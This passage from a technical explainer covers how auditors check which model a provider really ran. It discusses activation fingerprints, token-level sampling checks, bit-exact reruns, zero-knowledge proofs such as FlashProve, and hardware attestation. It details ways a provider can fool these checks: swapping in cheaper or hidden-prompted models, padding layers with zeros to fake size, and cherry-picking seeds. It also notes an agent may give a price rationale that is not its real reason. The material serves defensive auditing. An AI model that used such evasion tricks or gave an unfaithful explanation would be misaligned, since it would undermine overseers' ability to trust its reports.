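| Type or number of GPUs, or attention software | at most 28 |
| *Limit for accepting the run* | *38* |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
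| A different model | at least 125 |

The limits on the digits also caught a provider that claimed 32-bit arithmetic but used a 16-bit format. Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy with no false alarms. They chose the limits after seeing how much the honest runs varied, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than the detected substitutions, most of which missed the limit by a wide margin. The margin was small when the provider used 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic, and Ong and colleagues expect slight changes to the prompt or light retraining to be much harder to detect.

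Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, are more optimistic about detecting light retraining. They compare the model's logits (its scores for all possible next tokens, before conversion to probabilities) on short test sequences hidden among the user's tokens. Changing only the batch size produced a total difference in the logits of at most 10.91. A single training step on one text produced a difference of at least 471, and 8-bit quantisation at least 3,499. They therefore suggest a limit of 15 to 20 on the total difference. But they used small models and varied only the batch size in their honest runs. Other GPUs and software would add to the honest differences, so the gap would probably be narrower for a commercial provider.

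Activation fingerprints have a more basic weakness. Karvonen and colleagues point out that they show that the text and the activations match, but not that the model chose the text. A provider could use a cheap model to write the paragraph about price and place the order, then run the contracted model over the finished text to get a valid fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many servers sample by adding a random number to each token's logit and picking the highest total:

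chosen token = the token i with the highest ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T · g<sub>i</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the logit, T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and g<sub>i</sub> is a random number generated from the seed. An auditor with the seed can therefore work out which token the model should have written. The score for each position is the highest total the auditor computes minus the total for the token the provider reported.

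Suppose the temperature is 1 and the agent is about to name a supplier. The auditor computes logits of 4.0 for A and 3.9 for B, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. The totals are 4.2 and 4.5, so the agent should write B. The score is 0 if the provider reported B and 0.3, the difference between the totals, if it reported A. Rounding could explain a report of A only if it had changed that difference by at least 0.3.

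In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. To judge the rest, they averaged the scores over many tokens and compared the average with those of honest runs on several GPU set-ups. They could detect a copy of the model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens. They usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the key-value cache with 8 bits per number. For one model, they could not reliably use the average score to tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. A single purchase order of a few hundred tokens would therefore be long enough to detect a crude substitution but not a subtle one.

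They also propose their own activation fingerprint, which detected the 4-bit copy from only two tokens. It has the same weakness as other fingerprints, so they recommend using both checks when the stakes are high.

A company that rents an open-weight model can run a version of the token check today without the provider's help. The company requests answers at temperature 0, where no seed is needed, and compares each token with the one its own copy of the model ranks highest. A dishonest provider could pass this check by using the right model only for requests at temperature 0.

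Any tolerance lets a dishonest provider make some changes undetected, because the auditor cannot tell a deliberate change from a rounding difference if both have effects of the same size.

### Reproducing every bit

The alternative is to make the repeat match exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that this is usually possible on ordinary servers, at full speed, if the provider logs the conditions that determine the order of the additions:

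- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format the server uses
- how the provider splits the model across several GPUs
- the versions of the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass

The first four seldom change during use, so the provider mainly has to add one whole number per forward pass. If the server processes new prompts and continues old replies in the same pass, it must also log which requests are new, which are continuing, and how long each one is. The auditor still needs the prompt, seed and sampling settings to check the choice of tokens.

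Cankaya tested this with two widely used software packages and models from several developers, including Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit. Two A100 GPUs at different hosting companies also gave identical results, so small flaws in individual chips don't matter. The number of other requests in the batch affected the results, but their content did not.

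The exceptions came from kernels that let parallel parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which can vary from run to run. Cankaya found such kernels only among those for models with weights in small integer formats. A quantised version of Qwen3-8B gave identical results across runs with one kernel and different results with another, so a provider can often avoid the problem by choosing a different kernel.

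An auditor may not have the same GPUs as the provider. H100 and H200 GPUs gave identical results in Cankaya's tests, but an A100 and an H100 did not. For such cases, Cankaya wrote an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of a particular GPU.

The emulator has three main parts. The first imitates the circuits that multiply matrices. On an A100, for example, these circuits add eight products to a running total at once, after shifting them all to the scale of the largest and cutting off the digits that no longer fit. The second reproduces the approximations that NVIDIA's chips use for functions such as exponentials. Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input, which takes 4 gigabytes for one function. The third follows the order in which each kernel adds its partial results, using a catalogue of the kernel the software chooses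 for each matrix size.

Cankaya compared the emulator with real GPUs running the small model Qwen3-4B. The emulator reproduced every recorded value in an MLP block on four types of GPU. On an A100, it also matched all 71 million recorded values in an attention block at a length of 4,000 tokens, as well as a complete pass through the model's 36 layers.

On an H100 with an input of 100 tokens, 37.9% of the emulator's values for one operation differed from the GPU's, because NVIDIA's standard library used a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not cover. With 250 tokens or more, the same test found no differences. The auditor has to know which kernel ran. On an L40 with 8,000 tokens, the emulator exactly matched one NVIDIA library, but 16.7% of the block's outputs differed from those of another library that added the numbers in a different order.

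Other researchers have independently reproduced part of this. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that imitates the matrix circuits of several GPUs and matched their results bit for bit on all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. These are much smaller calculations than a forward pass. Cankaya's emulator does not yet handle chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights and include most frontier models. Rerunning several mixture-of-experts models on the same type of GPU reproduced their results exactly, so there is broader evidence for rerunning a model on matching hardware than for emulation.

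Exact matching can reveal changes that a tolerance would hide. When Cankaya replayed runs from an A100 on an H100 without the emulator, a different quantisation format caused differences 26.7 times as large as those from the change of GPU alone. A different batch size caused differences only 1.08 times as large, which was too small to detect. An auditor who accepted approximate matches would therefore probably not notice if the provider had added unlogged requests to the batch. This may not matter to the company that ordered from B, but it would matter to a regulator checking how a provider uses its hardware.

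Exact matching also makes the log smaller, because the provider can store a hash of the last layer's activations at the last token. Almost any earlier deviation will change that hash.

A provider can avoid logging the batch size by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These kernels can be slow. Cankaya cites an early version that reduced throughput by about 20%. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop when only one request in a batch needed exact repeatability, because all the others had to use the slower kernels too. *CoRun* (2026) proposes keeping most of the fast kernels and padding their inputs to a fixed shape. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models, so the slowdown may also depend on how well a developer adapts the kernels to its own model.

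Even a "deterministic mode" does not guarantee an exact repeat. *Vosti* (2026) requires identical logits at every position in every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and random sampler state. Two widely used packages failed this test in their deterministic modes when the researchers varied conditions such as how the server split long prompts. An auditor should therefore test a provider's set-up under realistic loads before treating a mismatch as evidence of tampering.

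### Rechecking a random sample

An auditor doesn't have to repeat every run. If a provider alters a fraction f of its responses and the auditor rechecks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered response is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, it doesn't matter whether the provider has handled a hundred thousand responses or a billion. Rarer alterations require proportionally larger samples. At f = 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 rechecks for the same 95%.

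The formula assumes that a recheck always recognises an altered response. If it succeeds only half the time, the effective fraction falls to 0.5% and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 78%. An approximate test can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, 300 rechecks of an entirely honest provider would produce at least one flag about 95% of the time. The auditor would need stronger evidence before accusing anyone, such as a second test or an unusually large number of flags. A reliable exact match largely avoids false alarms.

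Random checks deter cheating only if the provider can't tell which responses the auditor will check and can't change its records afterwards. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor behaves like an ordinary user until the provider has sent the answer and a commitment to the logits. The auditor then asks for a cryptographic proof, so it doesn't have to repeat the computation itself.

Cankaya estimates what such checks would cost for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Repeating 50 batches of 64 requests, with 6,000 tokens each, takes

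2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 50 × 64 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations

Checking the 3,200 requests would keep about three high-end server processors busy for a day, or at least 30 with the extra work of emulation. If the requests are independent draws, the check has a 96% probability of detecting alterations to 0.1% of responses. If the provider alters whole batches, the sample amounts to only 50 draws, and the probability falls to about 5%. Drawing the same number of requests from more batches would raise this probability, but exact matching may require the auditor to reproduce the conditions of each batch.

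Sampling is meant to catch repeated cheating, and a sample is unlikely to include any particular order. If the provider altered only the order to supplier B out of 10,000 orders, a random sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it. An auditor who has doubts about that order should rerun the computation behind it.

### What a matching repeat establishes

An exact match shows that these weights, given this input, seed and settings, produce this text. A company that rents an open-weight model can check this itself, but checking a closed model requires an auditor whom both the company and the provider trust with the weights.

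That auditor must also know that the weights belong to the right model. If the provider had quietly replaced the contracted model with a cheaper one and handed over the replacement's weights, every repeat would match. Publishing a commitment to the weights in advance would stop the provider from changing them later. The auditor could check whether they belong to the model the company originally tested by repeating some of the company's early trials, if someone logged them.

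The log can be misleading even if every entry is accurate. A provider that chooses the seed could run the purchase several times and log only the run that ended in an order to B, and a repeat of that run would match the log perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that the customer set the seed for each request, which removes that choice. The log may also be missing entries. The company can check it against its own purchase records, but a regulator who wants to know about all of a provider's computation has no such records and would need other evidence, such as evidence from the hardware.

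An exact repeat of the run gives the auditor every activation from the original, so the auditor can apply probes and graphs to them without relying on the provider for the data. The repeat by itself does not show why the agent chose B, because the agent will write the same paragraph about price even if the manager's email decided the order.

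## Cryptographic proofs that a model was run correctly

Repeating a run requires the weights, which providers of closed models rarely give to customers. A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check the run without them. After running the model, the provider computes the proof, a file that lets anyone check the run but reveals nothing else about the weights. For the order to supplier B, the provider would send the proof along with the agent's text, and the company's auditor could check it on an ordinary processor.

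In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces cryptographic proofs of correct execution for a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the provider commits to a model once and then proves for each response that this model produced it. To do so, the provider has to rewrite the network as arithmetic on whole numbers and prove that each layer's output follows from the previous layer's output.

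### The statement the provider proves

The provider publishes a commitment c to the model's weights before serving any requests. The simplest kind is a cryptographic hash of the weights together with a long random number. The provider can't find different weights that produce the same c, and nobody can work out the weights from c.

The provider also publishes the architecture A, which includes the number of layers, their widths and the arrangement of the attention. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out what the proof then establishes. For architecture A, input x, output y and commitment c, there are some weights W such that

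W opens c, and f<sub>A</sub>(W, x; s) = y

"Opens" means that W and the random number together produce c. The function f<sub>A</sub> stands for all the forward passes of the architecture, with fixed rules for rounding and for choosing tokens, and s is the random seed if the model samples. Only W and the random number stay private. Practical systems prove that the provider knows such weights. Proving only that they exist would be a weak claim, because countless weight files could produce the same short commitment, even though nobody can find a second one.

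The statement doesn't include the model's name or describe how the weights were trained or tested. The company has to learn from another source that c belongs to the model it contracted for. It also needs the complete input. If the provider adds its own instructions to the company's prompt, x includes them, and an auditor who has only the company's prompt can't check the proof for this order.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

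Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass consists of matrix multiplication. Suppose X holds two activations for each of two tokens, W holds the weights of a tiny layer, and the provider reports the product Y. A semicolon starts a new row:

X = [1, 2; 3, 4], W = [5, 6; 7, 8], Y = [19, 22; 43, 50]

An auditor could recompute Y. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster check. The auditor picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether X(Wr) = Yr. With r = (1, 2):

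- Wr = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
- X(Wr) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- Yr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The results agree. If the provider had reported 51 instead of 50 in the last entry, Yr would have been (63, 145), and the auditor would have noticed the mismatch.

The check saves work only on matrices larger than these. For 1,000 tokens and a layer of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, computing the product takes about 67 billion multiplications, while Freivalds' check takes about 84 million because it only multiplies a matrix by a single list.

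A dishonest provider could pass if it knew r in advance. With r = (1, 0), for example, the auditor ignores the second column of Y and misses the false 51. The auditor must therefore choose r at random from a large range after the provider has fixed Y. Proof systems use a finite field, which is the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Arithmetic wraps around at p, as hours do on a clock, so with p = 101 the number 143 becomes 42. If Y is wrong anywhere, the auditor misses the error with probability at most 1/p, which is less than one in two quintillion for p = 2<sup>61</sup> − 1.

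Freivalds' check is poorly suited to closed models because the auditor needs W to compute Wr. The auditor would also have to see the activations between the layers, which could reveal a lot about the weights.

### From one product to the whole network

Each entry of Y is the sum of the products of matching entries in one row of X and one column of W. The sumcheck protocol lets a provider prove the value of such a sum to an auditor who needs the value of the summed function at only one random point.

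Take the function g(a, b) = 2a + b + 3ab, where a and b can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the provider claims that they add up to 9.

1. The provider adds up the cases b = 0 and b = 1 but leaves a open, and sends the result, 7a + 1. The auditor inserts a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
2. The auditor picks a random value for a, say 5, so the provider now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 7 × 5 + 1 = 36. It sends g(5, b) = 16b + 10. The auditor inserts b = 0 and b = 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36.
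3. The auditor picks a random value for b, say 3. The provider's last formula gives 58, and the auditor calculates g(5, 3) = 10 + 3 + 45 = 58 directly.

A provider that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different formula in the first step, such as 8a + 1. At a = 5 this gives 41 instead of the correct 36, so the provider would have to defend another false number. The false formula 8a + 1 and the correct formula 7a + 1 agree only at a = 0. Unless the auditor picks a point where the false and correct formulas agree in one of the rounds, the error carries through to the last step, where the auditor detects it.

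The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of products. A sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds, because 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192. To apply the protocol to a matrix product, one writes the position of each entry in binary and constructs a polynomial for each matrix that equals each entry at its position. The polynomial also has values at points between the entries, and the auditor randomly chooses such points. After the last round, the auditor needs one value from the polynomial for X and one from the polynomial for W.

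The auditor gets the value for W from the commitment. Proof systems use commitments that let the provider reveal a single value of the polynomial, with a short proof that the value is right. The auditor doesn't have X either, but X came from the previous layer, so the provider can prove the value for X by running the protocol again on that layer.

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to prove that any calculation arranged in layers was run correctly, with a method now called GKR. The proof works backward from the output to the prompt, both of which the auditor has. At each layer, it turns a claim about the layer's output into a claim about its input, and the auditor never sees the activations in between.

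In this form, the provider and the auditor must exchange messages in every round. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the exchange by computing each random number as a hash of everything the provider has sent so far. The provider can't pick convenient numbers, since any change to its messages changes the hash. The provider can then put all its messages into one file, and random masks keep them from leaking information about the weights. Such a file is called a zkSNARK if it is also short and quick to check.

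A language model generates its reply one token at a time, which complicates the proof. A naive proof of this loop would grow with the square of the reply's length, so *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that the finished sequence is correct. Recomputation uses a similar shortcut.

### Why softmax, normalisation and rounding are expensive

A finite field has addition and multiplication, but no useful way to compare the size of two numbers, and no rounding or exponentials. The provider has to build all of these from additions and multiplications.

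a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance* explains that a proof system can check the division x ÷ y without carrying it out. The provider supplies the quotient q and remainder r, and the system checks that x = qy + r. For 17 ÷ 5, q is 3 and r is 2. The provider must also prove that the remainder is smaller than 5, because q = 2 and r = 7 satisfy the equation too. Such a range check usually involves splitting a number into smaller pieces and proving something about each one.

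Normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers, needs a square root as well as a division. For a variance of 50, the provider can supply 7 as the square root rounded down and prove that 7<sup>2</sup> ≤ 50 < 8<sup>2</sup>, which takes two more range checks.

Softmax needs exponentials, which systems such as those Gong and colleagues studied look up in a public table of inputs and outputs instead of calculating with the formula. A lookup argument proves that every input-output pair the provider used is in the table. This takes a lot of computation because there are so many lookups. In attention, each token has a score for itself and every earlier token, so 1,000 tokens produce about 500,000 scores. Llama 3 70B computes such a set of scores 64 times in each of its 80 layers, or about 2.6 billion scores in all.

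Models usually run on floating-point numbers, and even addition of these is computationally demanding to prove. A processor has to shift the two numbers to the same scale, add them, and round the result. Proving these steps takes several range checks, and a single large matrix product contains billions of additions.

Quantisation removes most of that work. With a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.37 becomes the whole number 37, and with a step size of 0.1, an activation of 1.2 becomes 12. Their product is exactly 444, which represents 0.444. A sum of 8,192 products of 8-bit integers never exceeds 2<sup>27</sup> in magnitude, so it fits in a field with p near 2<sup>31</sup> without wrapping round. The provider has to prove only one rounding step per sum, when it scales the total back down. Exact sums also remove the rounding differences between honest runs of the same computation.

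The proof then applies to the integer version of the model, which can write different text. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test of 192 replies generated by ordinary floating-point software. Every reply contained at least one token that differed from the one FlashProve's integer model ranked highest. The researchers scored these replies without producing full proofs, and the mismatches do not mean that anyone had substituted a model. But a provider that wants to prove its answers would have to serve the integer version to its customers, or the proof might cover a different answer from the one the customer received. FlashProve also offers a looser rule that allows tokens other than the highest-ranked one, which gives a dishonest provider more room to cheat.

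### What a proof costs

The early systems were slow. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed about 25 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gong and colleagues say that an earlier system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and they describe it as end-to-end. Gailly and colleagues disagree, saying that zkLLM covers only specific components such as softmax and that zkGPT is a partial implementation for a single token.

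DeepProve, by contrast, proves every token of a reply. It proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 a minute when several machines share the work. Its developer, Lagrange Labs, has released the prover, the verifier and layer-by-layer benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the measurements.

Some other published figures cover only parts of a model or very limited hardware, and noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* collects several of them. The reported time for zkPyTorch is 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core. NanoZK took about 6.3 seconds to prove one MLP, or 43 seconds with setup. Its attention proofs took 0.9 seconds at a width of 16 and 184 seconds at a width of 256. Its measurements of complete layers stop at a width of 128, and its figure of 68 seconds for a layer 768 wide is a projection. For comparison, Llama 3 70B has a width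 of 8,192.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | GPU | Under 15 minutes per proof | About 200 KB | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32 processor threads | 21.8 seconds per proof | – | – |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3 8B | One processor core | 150 seconds per token | – | – |
| NanoZK | One MLP | – | 6.3 seconds, or 43 with setup | – | 0.02 seconds |
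| DeepProve | GPT-2 | One machine | 174 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | One machine | 86 tokens a minute | – | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 GPU | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU, 24 processor cores | 110 tokens a second | 18.78 MB | 17 to 21 seconds |

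The table's rows measure different things, so they don't show a steady rate of progress. The first two give the time for one proof, and a per-token figure would depend on how many tokens that proof covered. Dividing Attestable's speed by zkPyTorch's would compare a data-centre GPU with a single processor core. Even ratios from a single paper need checking. noze found that *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 preprint, puts the overhead of proving at about 1,000 times the original computation, but the two timings printed beside that claim give a ratio of 75.

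*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents the largest model in the literature, ZK-DeepSeek. This is a provable version of the DeepSeek model, whose full version has 671 billion parameters. Its proofs stay the same size however long the computation is, because each proof can confirm the ones before it, and they need no secret setup by a trusted party. But translating a model into a provable form is a smaller achievement than proving whole replies at a practical speed, so the parameter count alone doesn't put ZK-DeepSeek ahead of FlashProve.

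### Attestable and FlashProve

Attestable, an Israeli start-up, announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. Its founders told CTech (*RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*) that they had made a breakthrough in zero-knowledge proofs, and that they want AI companies to be able to prove their security to governments and to one another.

noze compared the company's launch announcement with its technical post. The announcement presented practical proofs as a solved problem, while the post described the results as "alpha" and listed limits. The system handled up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B itself can process. It proved softmax and other non-linear steps in floating point but converted the matrix products to 8-bit integers. It reached 53 tokens a second on one sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 on four sequences of 4,000.

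In August, nobody outside the company could repeat these measurements. Outsiders also couldn't check the claimed 100 bits of security, because the post didn't name the proof system or give the parameters that determine how hard a proof is to forge. At 100 bits, each attempt at forgery would have about a 2<sup>−100</sup> chance of success. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Attestable had still not published its code in November.

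Anthropic published FlashProve's code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes how FlashProve fits Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, on one GPU. The model uses about 17 billion parameters for any one token, and the prover loads these weights in layer-sized pieces. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae reports that the earlier system VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model.

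FlashProve reports 110 tokens a second and Attestable reports 53 to 77, but FlashProve's model needs less computation per token. If Gemma 4 31B uses all its parameters for every token, multiplying speed by parameters per token gives about 1,600 to 2,400 billion parameters a second for Attestable and about 1,900 billion for FlashProve. Neither is clearly faster on this crude measure, though Attestable reports much faster verification and others can check FlashProve's results.

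For the company in the supplier example, the extra computation would be noticeable but manageable. At 110 tokens a second, a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds of GPU time to prove, so proving 10,000 orders would take about 26 hours on one H100 and produce 188 GB of proofs. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 threads and 21 seconds on one, so an auditor with enough memory would finish sooner by checking 24 proofs at once, each on its own thread. All 10,000 would then take about two and a half hours.

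For a provider with millions of customers, the overhead matters more. Anthropic found that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same text as a prompt, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Generating text takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the ratio would be lower if compared with the GPU time for a full reply. A provider could also prove only a random sample of its responses, as with recomputation.

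FlashProve has other limits that would keep it out of most present uses:

- It handles at most 1,024 tokens, prompt included. Two quotes, an email and a paragraph of reasoning might fit, but a long chain of thought wouldn't.
- It works only for mixture-of-experts models and only if the model picks its tokens deterministically.
- It hides the weights but not the architecture, which many developers also keep secret.
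- The time a proof takes to generate could leak information about the weights.

The main benchmark tested proofs of only one generated token per request, although Ticong reports that checking every token did not measurably change the speed. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

An auditor also has to trust the program that checks the proof, since a mistake in it could let a false proof through. FlashProve has two such programs. The slower one is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and comes with a Lean proof that it accepts only valid statements. The faster one, written in C++, agreed with it on every test but has no such proof. According to Help Net Security, the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not describe exactly the same system, and someone would have to compare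 them by hand.

If these problems were solved, proofs would help more than individual customers. Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one being sold, and regulators could require providers to serve only approved models. Proofs would also help an honest provider whose server was compromised, because an intruder who altered the weights or the reply could not produce a valid proof for the result. Hardware attestation may provide some of the same assurance with much less overhead, but it requires trusting the hardware.

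### Large models that do the work of small ones

The statement at the start of this section requires only that *some* weights open the commitment and produce the output. Gong and colleagues show how a provider could exploit this to sell a small model as a large one while still producing a valid proof.

A transformer layer computes a change F(x) and adds it to its input, giving x + F(x). If all the weights that determine F are zero, the layer outputs its input unchanged. A provider with a 6-layer model can therefore declare a 12-layer architecture, fill the other six layers with zeros and commit to the resulting weights. It then answers customers using only the 6-layer model. When an auditor asks for a proof, the provider proves the 12-layer run, which produces the same text.

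The provider can also make the model look wider by repeating each list of activations, so that (3, 5) becomes (3, 5, 3, 5). The average and the spread stay the same, so normalisation has the same effect on every copy. Further weights keep the copies separate, and the last layer uses only one of them. This trick fails if the architecture marks token positions with a fixed formula that depends on the width, because the auditor's check would expose the mismatch. Many recent models mark positions in other ways that don't expose the trick.

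Gong and colleagues tested both tricks together on a small transformer and compared it with an honest model of the declared size.

| Model | Declared layers and width | Time to process a prompt | Time to generate a token | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, declared honestly | 6 × 512 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45.6 KB |
| Small model, declared as large | 12 × 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 4.81 | 88.3 KB |
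| Large model, declared honestly | 12 × 1,024 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.74 | 88.3 KB |

Times are shown as multiples of those in the first row. The disguised model answered as fast as the small one, but its proofs looked like those of the large one. The cryptography still holds, because the committed weights do produce the output, but the proof isn't evidence of how much computing the provider did.

A provider would gain more from the trick if it had to produce proofs less often. Suppose the declared model costs three times as much to run as the hidden one, and a proof costs 72 times as much as an honest run. The trick would then cut the provider's total cost by about 1% if it had to prove every response, and by about 60% if it had to prove one in a thousand.

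The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference doubted that providers would have much reason to do this. Customers mostly judge a model by its answers, so an extreme exaggeration would probably attract attention and a small one would save little. The incentive is stronger where a price list or regulation refers to the number of parameters, or where an auditor wants to use proofs to estimate how much computing a provider does.

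The trick fails if the weights are public. Anyone can download Llama 4 Maverick, repeat the commitment step with the provider's random number and compare the result with the published commitment. A file with zeros in half its layers would give a different value. The trick also fails if an evaluator has inspected a closed model's weights and vouches for its commitment. If the evaluator has only tested the model's answers, the weights could have included layers of zeros from the start. The company would still get the model that the evaluator tested, but it couldn't rely on the stated size.

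Closing the gap for private weights is difficult. A provider could prove that its weight matrices are not all zero, but this would take more computation, and Gong and colleagues expect that an attacker could design non-zero weights that have equally little effect. In the widening trick, for instance, many of the added weights are ordinary copies of existing ones. Unexpected test prompts during an audit would make cheating riskier but would not rule it out.

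### What the proof leaves open about the order

If the provider serves an openly available model and proves the whole run, the auditor knows that every multiplication behind the order to supplier B was correct, including those that processed the manager's email. The proof doesn't show whether price was the reason for the order.

To see why, reduce the agent to a single sum. It orders from B if the total is positive, and each of three facts (B is cheaper, the manager favours B, A delivers sooner) contributes a fixed number:

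| | B is cheaper | Manager favours B | A delivers sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 14 | −9 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 19 | 0 | −9 | 10 |

Both models order from B. Suppose they also write the same paragraph about price. The paragraph is accurate for Model 2 but not for Model 1, which would have chosen A without the email. Each provider can produce a valid proof, and the statements being proved contain the same architecture, prompt and text. They differ only in the commitment, which looks like a random number. A proof that revealed which model had weighed the email more heavily would not be zero-knowledge.

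If the weights are public, an auditor can inspect the model's internal computation, but interpreting a real network still requires probes and attribution graphs, and a proof doesn't make these tools more accurate. A provider could also prove more than the model's run, for example that a second program produced a given output when run on the reasoning, but someone would still have to show that this program detects what it should.

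Proofs can make one of the faithfulness tests more reliable. When the auditor asks for the same order without the manager's line, a proof against the same commitment shows that the same weights handled both requests. If the model also picks its tokens deterministically, each prompt has only one result, so a change from B to A would show that this order depended on the line. The range of 67% to 78% that remained when the agent sampled at random would no longer apply. An unchanged order would be as ambiguous as before, and each further deletion would add about nine seconds of proving.

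## How hardware attestation works for an AI model

To use hardware attestation, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its memory and code. The processor signs a report, which serves as the attestation. For the order to supplier B, the auditor would check this report and a signed receipt for the agent's reply. Both checks are quick, but the auditor has to trust both the hardware and whoever reviewed the software.

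### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation starts with a private signing key inside the chip. According to NVIDIA, the key in each Blackwell GPU is fused in at the factory, and no software, firmware or host system can read it. The chip maker issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The signature identifies the device but not its software, so the machine also records what it starts. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next component before running it and adds the hash to a protected register:

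new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here ‖ joins two strings, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. The firmware records the operating system in this way, and the operating system records the program that serves the model. Software can add to the register but can't reset it without a restart, so an altered operating system can't erase the hash that the firmware recorded before starting it. The final value, called a measurement, depends on every component and their order.

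Cloud servers usually run as virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer under a control program called the hypervisor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines by encrypting each machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor doesn't have. TDX keeps one register for the virtual machine's initial contents and four for what it loads later.

A large model also needs a GPU, and the operator could tap the link between the CPU and the GPU. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode agree on a shared key and encrypt the data passing between them.

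The auditor then sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The processor includes it in the signed report along with the measurements. Without a nonce, the provider could save one report from a machine running the expected software and reuse it indefinitely. On TDX, a separate protected program from Intel signs the report. The GPU signs its own report with a key that it creates at each boot and certifies with its permanent key.

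The auditor must also know that the two reports come from the same machine. A provider could connect the confidential virtual machine to an ordinary GPU and forward the challenge to a genuine confidential GPU elsewhere. Phala, a company that routes requests to models hosted on such hardware, warns in its *TCB and Claims* documentation that a valid GPU report doesn't by itself prove a link to the CPU. In Schambach and colleagues' system, software inside the virtual machine requests the GPU's attestation. An auditor who has reviewed that software and finds its hash among the CPU's measurements can conclude that the software checked the GPU.

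### Reference values and the release of the key

A measurement is only a hash, so the verifier needs a list of acceptable ones, known as reference values. For an NVIDIA GPU, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked them.
2. It checks the report's signature and the nonce.
3. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for them.
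4. It compares every measurement with those values.

Checking the CPU's report is similar, but the serving software varies more between providers. The provider can supply a log of everything the machine loaded. The auditor applies the hash formula to each entry in turn, and if the result matches the register value in the signed report, the log is complete and in the right order. Phala tells customers to then compare the software's hash with an approved list from an independent source. The software name and version number given by the provider don't count as evidence.

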